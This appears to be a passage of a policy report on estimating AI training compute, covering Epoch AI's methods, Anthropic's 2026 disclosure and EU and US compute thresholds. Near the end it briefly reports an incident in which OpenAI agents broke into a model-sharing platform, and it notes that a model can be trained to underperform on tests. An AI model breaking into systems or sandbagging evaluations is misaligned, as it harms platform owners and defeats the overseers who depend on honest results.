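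Shared errors don't cancel, however many models there are. If every estimate were double the true value, the estimated growth rate would still be right, but the trend line would be too high. At fivefold growth a year, models would appear to have reached any given amount of compute about five months earlier than they did. A bias that grows over time also distorts the growth rate. If the estimates were accurate at the start of the six years and four times the true value at the end, true growth of about fourfold a year would look like fivefold. Benchmark imputation could cause this kind of drift, because newer models get more performance from each unit of compute.

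Published intervals usually leave out the uncertainty caused by limited disclosure. For the largest models since 2018, Epoch AI found that training compute grew 4.2-fold a year, with an 80% interval of 3.7 to 4.6. It calculated the interval by bootstrapping: repeatedly drawing random samples from the models in the dataset and refitting the trend to each sample. Results were similar whether it used the top 5, 10 or 15 models. Neither check would reveal an error common to all the records, or the absence of a model that never had a compute value.

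Missing data affected even the breakdown of that trend. Faster chips, more chips and longer training contributed growth of 1.41, 1.69 and 1.53 times a year respectively, which multiply to about 3.6, less than the overall growth rate. Epoch attributes the shortfall to different models lacking different values. Using only models with all three values gives 4.3 times a year.

The missing frontier models could bias the trend in either direction. If developers are hiding very large runs, the real frontier is higher than the chart shows. But the models with the most compute aren't always the most capable. In September 2025, Epoch AI said that most state-of-the-art models in the two and a half years since GPT-4 had used less than three times its compute, although the largest runs had been growing fivefold a year. At that rate, compute would have grown more than fiftyfold over the period. If the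 missing models are mostly efficient ones, a trend line through the remaining points will overstate how much compute a leading model needs.

### Anthropic's disclosure

On December 4, 2026, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that outsiders tend to overestimate the compute behind the company's models. He said that most of the Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, had used less than 10²⁶ FLOP, and many had used considerably less. The Chinese news site IT之家, in *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), reports that McCandlish acknowledged a competitive disadvantage to releasing this information. According to *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a thread on the forum LessWrong, Anthropic clarified that the 10²⁶ FLOP figure includes post-training.

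Anthropic didn't give a total for any individual model. "Most" leaves room for several models above 10²⁶, and the statement doesn't identify them.

Anthropic's statement can't be used to check Epoch's estimates either. Epoch's list of models above 10²⁵ FLOP dates from mid-2025, so it has no Claude models from 2026. The nearest entry is Opus 4, which came out a year too early for the statement to cover. Epoch's estimate of 1.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP for Opus 4 now looks somewhat high if later models mostly needed less than 10²⁶. Epoch's broader claim from September 2025 holds up better, because three times its GPT-4 figure is about 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, well under the 10²⁶ in Anthropic's statement.

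An earlier correction of the same kind concerned Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Ethan Mollick, a writer on AI quoted on Simon Willison's blog, said that Anthropic contacted him after he published a piece about the model. Anthropic told him that it would not count as a 10²⁶ FLOP model and had cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train.

### How one outside estimate changed

Vladimir Nesov, who publishes detailed compute estimates on LessWrong, had guessed that Anthropic initially trained its Opus 4.x models with about 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP. In a reply to backslashN after the disclosure, he worked out what would have to change if the true figure were about a quarter of that.

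| Assumption | Original guess | Revised guess |
|---|---|---|
| Active parameters | 650 billion | 450 billion |
| Training tokens per active parameter | 120 | 60 |
| Number format | FP8 (8-bit) | BF16 (16-bit) |
| Training hardware, in H100 equivalents | 50,000 | 25,000 |
| Utilization when serving users | 60–70% | about 40% |

Under the 6ND rule, the first two rows account for the change. The original values give 6 × 650 billion × (120 × 650 billion), or 3.0 × 10²⁶ FLOP, and the revised values give 7.3 × 10²⁵. Halving the tokens per parameter halves the estimate. The smaller model halves it again, because parameters enter the formula twice when the amount of data is proportional to the model's size. The hardware-based estimate also falls fourfold, because Nesov now assumes half as many chips running in a format with half the peak speed.

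The utilization row concerns how busy Anthropic's chips are when serving the finished model to users. Nesov checked the model's size against Anthropic's likely profit margin per token sold. If the chips are less busy than Nesov assumed, each token costs more to produce, and the same margin implies a smaller model.

The revised set is plausible, but Anthropic's statement doesn't confirm any one of these changes. An upper limit on total compute restricts only the product of parameters and tokens, so Anthropic could have trained a 650-billion-parameter model on far less data and still stayed below 10²⁶ FLOP. Nesov also reads the statement as allowing for larger runs, and thinks the Mythos and Fable models, and probably Opus 5.5, may have exceeded that limit.

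### Why a large budget can mislead

Part of the overestimation may come from treating a company's total computing capacity as a guide to the size of its training runs. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* puts Anthropic's computing bill at almost $10 billion for July through September 2026. At $2 per H100-hour and 40% utilization, a run of 10²⁶ FLOP would cost about $140 million, or 1.4% of that quarter's bill. The rest can go to experiments, synthetic data, other models and serving customers.

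Epoch AI reasons this way about several models for which it has no numerical estimate. For example, it puts GPT-4.1 above 10²⁵ FLOP because the model outperformed GPT-4.5 and OpenAI had more hardware by then. Neither fact is strong evidence of how much compute OpenAI used, because better performance can come from better algorithms, and hardware only shows how much compute a developer could have used. The conclusion may well be right anyway, since 10²⁵ FLOP is a low threshold for a company of OpenAI's size.

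## How regulators use the estimates and what critics dispute

Several laws use training compute to decide which AI developers have extra duties. Developers have to work out for themselves whether their models exceed a law's threshold, since they have the records. Outside estimates such as Epoch's matter more when governments choose a threshold and predict how many models it will cover.

### The thresholds

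| Law | Threshold | Effect on a model above it |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10²³ FLOP | Probably a general-purpose model, if it generates language, or images or video from text |
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ FLOP | Presumed to pose systemic risk |
| California's SB 53 | 10²⁶ FLOP | A frontier model |
| New York's RAISE Act | 10²⁶ FLOP | A frontier model |

机器之心 reports the 10²⁶ figure for both states. California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027.

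The AI Act itself sets the 10²⁵ threshold. Developers of models above it must evaluate them, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and maintain adequate cybersecurity. These models are only presumed to pose systemic risk. A developer can argue that its model does not, and the Commission can designate a model that used less compute as posing systemic risk.

The European Commission set the lower threshold in its *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), which are not binding on developers. The Commission based it on eight models with roughly one billion parameters, whose training compute it estimated at 7.5 × 10²² to 6.5 × 10²³ FLOP. Classification also depends on what a model can do, so a model that only transcribes speech is not general-purpose, even if its developer used 10²⁴ FLOP to train it.

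*Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of state and international rules by the Washington think tank CSIS, finds that governments still disagree on key definitions and scope. These differences matter for compute estimates because different counting rules can produce very different totals for the same training run.

### What developers must count in the EU

An annex to the guidelines explains how to calculate training compute. The method differs between the two thresholds, so one model can have two legal compute figures. For the 10²³ threshold, developers count only the compute that directly contributes to updating the model's parameters. For the 10²⁵ threshold, they also count compute used for other work that improves the model, including generating synthetic data (training material written by a model), unless that data is public.

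The European Commission also expects developers to count the compute used to generate synthetic data they discard. If a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10, it is expected to count the compute for all 100. Suppose the model that generates the samples is the same size as the one being trained. At 2N operations per generated token, it takes 20N operations to produce each token the developer keeps, and training on that token takes another 6N. The total of 26N is more than four times the 6N per token that the 6ND rule gives.

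Developers can leave evaluations, failed experiments and research that only taught their staff how to train more efficiently out of a model's legal compute total. They can also leave out the training of a "teacher" model whose outputs the new model learns from, and of reward models, which score answers during reinforcement learning. The legal total can still be well above Epoch's main figure, because that figure may omit fine-tuning and outsiders rarely know how much synthetic data a developer generated.

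The Commission accepts any method of estimation and describes the two that Epoch uses. The developer must document its assumptions, and the estimate should be, in the developer's best judgment, accurate to within 30%. A developer that reports 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP for a model that actually took 1.04 × 10²⁵ is within that margin, even though the model is over the threshold.

One of the Commission's own estimates probably falls well outside the margin. For a language model with one billion parameters, trained for 370,000 hours on H100 chips, the Commission assumes 50% utilization and gets 6.5 × 10²³ FLOP. For 6ND to give the same total, the developer would have needed about 108 trillion tokens, three times as many as for any other model in the annex. More likely, utilization was far below 50%, or the chips were also used for other work, such as running a larger teacher model.

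The annex also has a mistake in its note on when 6ND applies. The note compares the text's length with the number of parameters, when it should compare it with the model's width. By the note's test, a model with a billion parameters could process billions of tokens at once before attention's compute mattered. In fact, attention takes as much compute as the parameters when the text's length in tokens reaches 12 times the width, or about 49,000 tokens for a model 4,096 wide.

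Developers must notify the Commission within two weeks of a model reaching 10²⁵ FLOP, or of learning that it will. Since August 2, 2026, the Commission has been able to fine them up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Developers have until August 2027 to comply for models already on the market before August 2, 2025.

### How much of this comes from Epoch

Epoch's influence is clearest in the methods. The Commission took advice from a pool of outside experts organized by its Joint Research Centre (JRC). Jaime Sevilla and Lennart Heim, who had both worked on Epoch's 2022 guide, wrote a study for the pool with Alexander Erben and Max Negele. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2025) cites the 2022 guide on both methods and gives the hardware formula as N × H × L × U, using the same four letters as the Commission's annex. A 2024 paper by Heim and Leonie Koessler has the same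 main title but is a separate work.

The Commission departed from the study on several points of substance:

| Question | JRC study | Commission |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold for systemic risk | Raise it to 10²⁶ FLOP | Keeps 10²⁵ FLOP |
| Reusable synthetic data | Leave out | Count unless public |
| Method | Report both | Choose any |
| Ten models of 10²⁵ FLOP each, combined into one mixture-of-experts model | 10²⁵ FLOP | Apparently 10²⁶ FLOP |

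The study did not lead to the 10²⁵ threshold either, because the AI Act entered into force in August 2024, a month before the JRC set up the expert pool. Sevilla also co-wrote an earlier JRC report, but the JRC began work on it only after EU lawmakers reached their final agreement in December 2023.

The most useful new evidence in the JRC study is a comparison of the two methods on 23 models from Epoch's database. The results differed by a factor of 1.4 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.68. The study recommends taking the geometric mean of the two estimates, which it says reduces the difference to about 1.18. But 1.18 is just the square root of 1.4. It is the distance from the mean to each estimate, and the true value could be further away. (The study's annex recommends the harmonic mean instead, without explaining the change.)

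An average difference of a factor of 1.4 also exceeds the Commission's 30% margin. A developer may still be able to meet the margin, because it can measure utilization and count its tokens.

### Forecasting how many models a threshold will cover

Regulators need to know roughly how many models they will have to oversee. Epoch projected in 2025 that the number of notable models above 10²⁶ FLOP would grow from about 10 in 2026 to more than 200 by 2030. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* forecasts 103 to 306 models above 10²⁵ FLOP by the end of 2028, and 45 to 148 above 10²⁶.

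The JRC study gives a much wider range. Its forecasts for three dates between August 2025 and August 2026 range from 25 to 2,007 models above 10²⁵ FLOP. A regulator would struggle to plan staffing from a range that wide. Yet the prospect of hundreds of models is one of the study's main reasons for recommending a higher threshold.

Epoch's estimates suit this use fairly well because independent errors tend to cancel out, as they do in trend lines. The larger uncertainties are how fast compute will grow and how many models have no estimate.

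A fixed threshold covers more models each year as training compute grows. One alternative in the JRC study is a moving threshold, set at a tenth of the compute of the largest known training run. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* estimates that such a rule would cover a fairly steady 14 to 16 new models a year. A moving threshold would also make the law depend heavily on one estimate. With Grok 4 as the largest known run, the threshold would be 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and a threefold error in the estimate of Grok 4's compute would move the threshold threefold for everyone. The JRC study adds that leading developers could influence the threshold by disclosing information strategically.

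### Deciding whether one model is over the line

Critics can fairly object that outside estimates are too imprecise to enforce a threshold. To be 95% sure that a model is above 10²⁵ FLOP, someone relying on Epoch's database would need an estimate of about 3 × 10²⁵ for a record graded Confident, 10²⁶ for Likely and 3 × 10²⁶ for Speculative.

How much the uncertainty matters depends on where the threshold is. Epoch's range for Claude Opus 4, 5 × 10²⁵ to 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP, is entirely above the EU threshold, so the uncertainty makes little difference there. But the range includes California's threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP, so the estimate can't establish whether the model exceeds it.

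Regulators don't need to rely on outside estimates. The European Commission can demand information from the developer. Outside estimates can still help it decide which developers to ask, but not for models whose training compute nobody has been able to estimate.

Developers might also report too little or nothing at all. The JRC study suggests several checks:

- **Comparing methods.** The regulator would ask for both estimates and check them against each other, and perhaps against energy use. The study treats a gap of more than tenfold as implausible, so this would catch only gross errors or careless fraud.
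- **Cloud providers' records.** These would give an upper limit on a customer's training runs. A developer could split the work among several providers, and about 75% of data centers are outside Europe.
- **Maps of large computing clusters.** Regulators could build these from company disclosures, chip sales or satellite images.
- **Test scores.** A model that performs unusually well for its reported compute would prompt an investigation.
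- **Whistleblowers.** Employees could report violations confidentially.

The test-score check has the same weakness as Epoch's benchmark imputation. A developer with better algorithms would look as if it were hiding compute.

Cluster maps would have to include fairly small sites. The JRC study cites a 2023 US executive order, since revoked, that required companies to report clusters with a peak above 10²⁰ FLOP/s, or about 100,000 H100s. At 40% utilization, a developer could complete a 10²⁵ FLOP run in 90 days with about 3,300 H100s and a 10²⁶ FLOP run with about 33,000, both well below the reporting threshold.

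This is partly why backslashN thinks Anthropic's disclosure is bad news for international agreements that depend on monitoring compute. One such proposal, Plan A, would make algorithmic progress public on the assumption that governments were monitoring every cluster large enough to exploit it. If dangerous models need less compute than planners assumed, governments will have more clusters to find, and the clusters will be easier to hide.

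### Whether there is a standard way to measure

Critics of thresholds also object that developers have no agreed way to count training compute. The JRC study acknowledges that no standard method covers all model designs and training techniques, although it builds on guidance from the Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading AI developers.

Most of the difficulty is in deciding which computations to count. The study would count a computation if it directly updates the final model's parameters, or if it produces training material that depends on the current state of the model. The games that Google DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo Zero played against itself for training meet the second test. Choosing each move took about 5.4 × 10¹³ FLOP and training on it took about 10¹¹, so leaving out the games would omit more than 99% of the compute. By the same test, the study leaves out ordinary synthetic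 text, because a developer can reuse it to train other models. The AI Act's preamble, however, lists synthetic data generation among the activities to count.

New number formats also complicate the count. The study suggests that the 6 in 6ND could fall to 0.16 for BitNet, a design that replaces most multiplications with simpler operations. The study gets 0.16 by dividing 6 by the factor by which BitNet reduces energy use per operation. With that figure, a run of 10²⁶ FLOP by the usual count would come out at about 2.7 × 10²⁴, below the EU threshold. But lower energy use doesn't mean fewer operations, and both the study and the Commission say elsewhere that operations count equally whatever their precision.

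A regulator can settle disputes like these by choosing a rule and publishing examples, as the Commission has largely done. The rule won't be right for every technique, but developers will at least know what to count. It doesn't resolve the deeper objection that even an accurate compute figure may be a poor guide to what a model can do.

### Whether compute still tracks capability

According to the JRC study, the machine learning researcher Sara Hooker argued in 2024 that the relationship between compute and capability was becoming less predictable, and that smaller models often outperformed larger ones. She also argued that neither 10²⁵ nor 10²⁶ had a clear scientific justification, and that fixed thresholds would soon be out of date.

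Heim and Koessler argue in their 2024 paper that compute should be only a first filter. Regulators would use it to pick out models that deserve a closer look, then use evaluations to decide what safeguards each model needs. The JRC study likewise recommends using compute to find the 10 to 20 most advanced models, without tying a number of FLOP to a fixed level of capability. If a smaller model turns out to be dangerous, the Commission can designate it individually.

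A threshold used as a filter still has to catch the leading models. Anthropic disclosed that most of its 2026 models fell below 10²⁶ FLOP, which is good reason to doubt that a 10²⁶ threshold does. Jared Kaplan goes further, according to 机器之心, saying that a developer might be able to stay at the frontier without ever using more than 10²⁶ FLOP on a single run, even with no limits on the pace of its research. Kaplan thinks algorithmic progress has driven most of the recent gains, although compute remains essential for research.

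The JRC study warned that if algorithms improved faster than training compute grew, regulators might have to lower the threshold, and might then need a cutoff date to avoid covering many older models. At the time, the study judged that compute was growing faster and recommended raising the threshold to 10²⁶. Anthropic's evidence comes from one company, which IT之家 says considers itself more efficient than its rivals. Even so, a threshold that misses most of a leading developer's new models isn't serving the purpose the study intended.

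Other measures also have problems. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed pretraining loss as a shared measure for safety limits. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a commenter from the evaluation group METR who thinks loss is much better than compute alone, because so much progress seems to come from using compute more efficiently. Kaplan calls loss an excellent research tool but sees three drawbacks to using it as a limit. One, according to 机器之心, is that developers could make their loss look worse at almost no commercial cost. Test scores measure capability more directly, but only after training, and a developer can train a model to underperform. Compute has a practical advantage because a developer can estimate it before training starts.

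### Anthropic's proposal for a lower threshold

Anthropic (2026) has proposed keeping a compute test but lowering the threshold. Its *Advanced AI Framework*, published in June, would apply new duties to companies that train models with more than 10²⁵ FLOP and either earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. A government agency would review the criteria at least once a year. Anthropic adds that a threshold based on capabilities may make sense later.

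According to IT之家, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said the company had regarded the 10²⁶ threshold as a starting point when it supported SB 53. He argued that because the rules relied on that number alone, they did not cover the Hugging Face incident, in which OpenAI agents broke into a platform for sharing AI models. He expects the lower threshold to affect Anthropic more than most other developers.

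David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, opposes the proposed 10²⁵ FLOP threshold. In October, 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) quoted his warning that a draft bill written by Anthropic would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley". EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026) reported his argument that the threshold is about one-hundredth of the compute of leading models, which he put at roughly 10²⁷ FLOP.

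That comparison looks wrong, because it implies twice the compute of the largest run Epoch knows of and more than ten times that of most Claude models released this year. Sacks has a stronger point about cost. At $2 per H100-hour and 40% utilization, a run of 10²⁵ FLOP costs about $14 million, which a well-funded startup can afford. A law with that threshold and no other test would therefore reach many small companies, and more of them each year as chips get cheaper. The revenue and spending tests in Anthropic's June framework would exempt most of them, so a bill's effect on startups depends much more on whether it keeps those tests than on its compute threshold.
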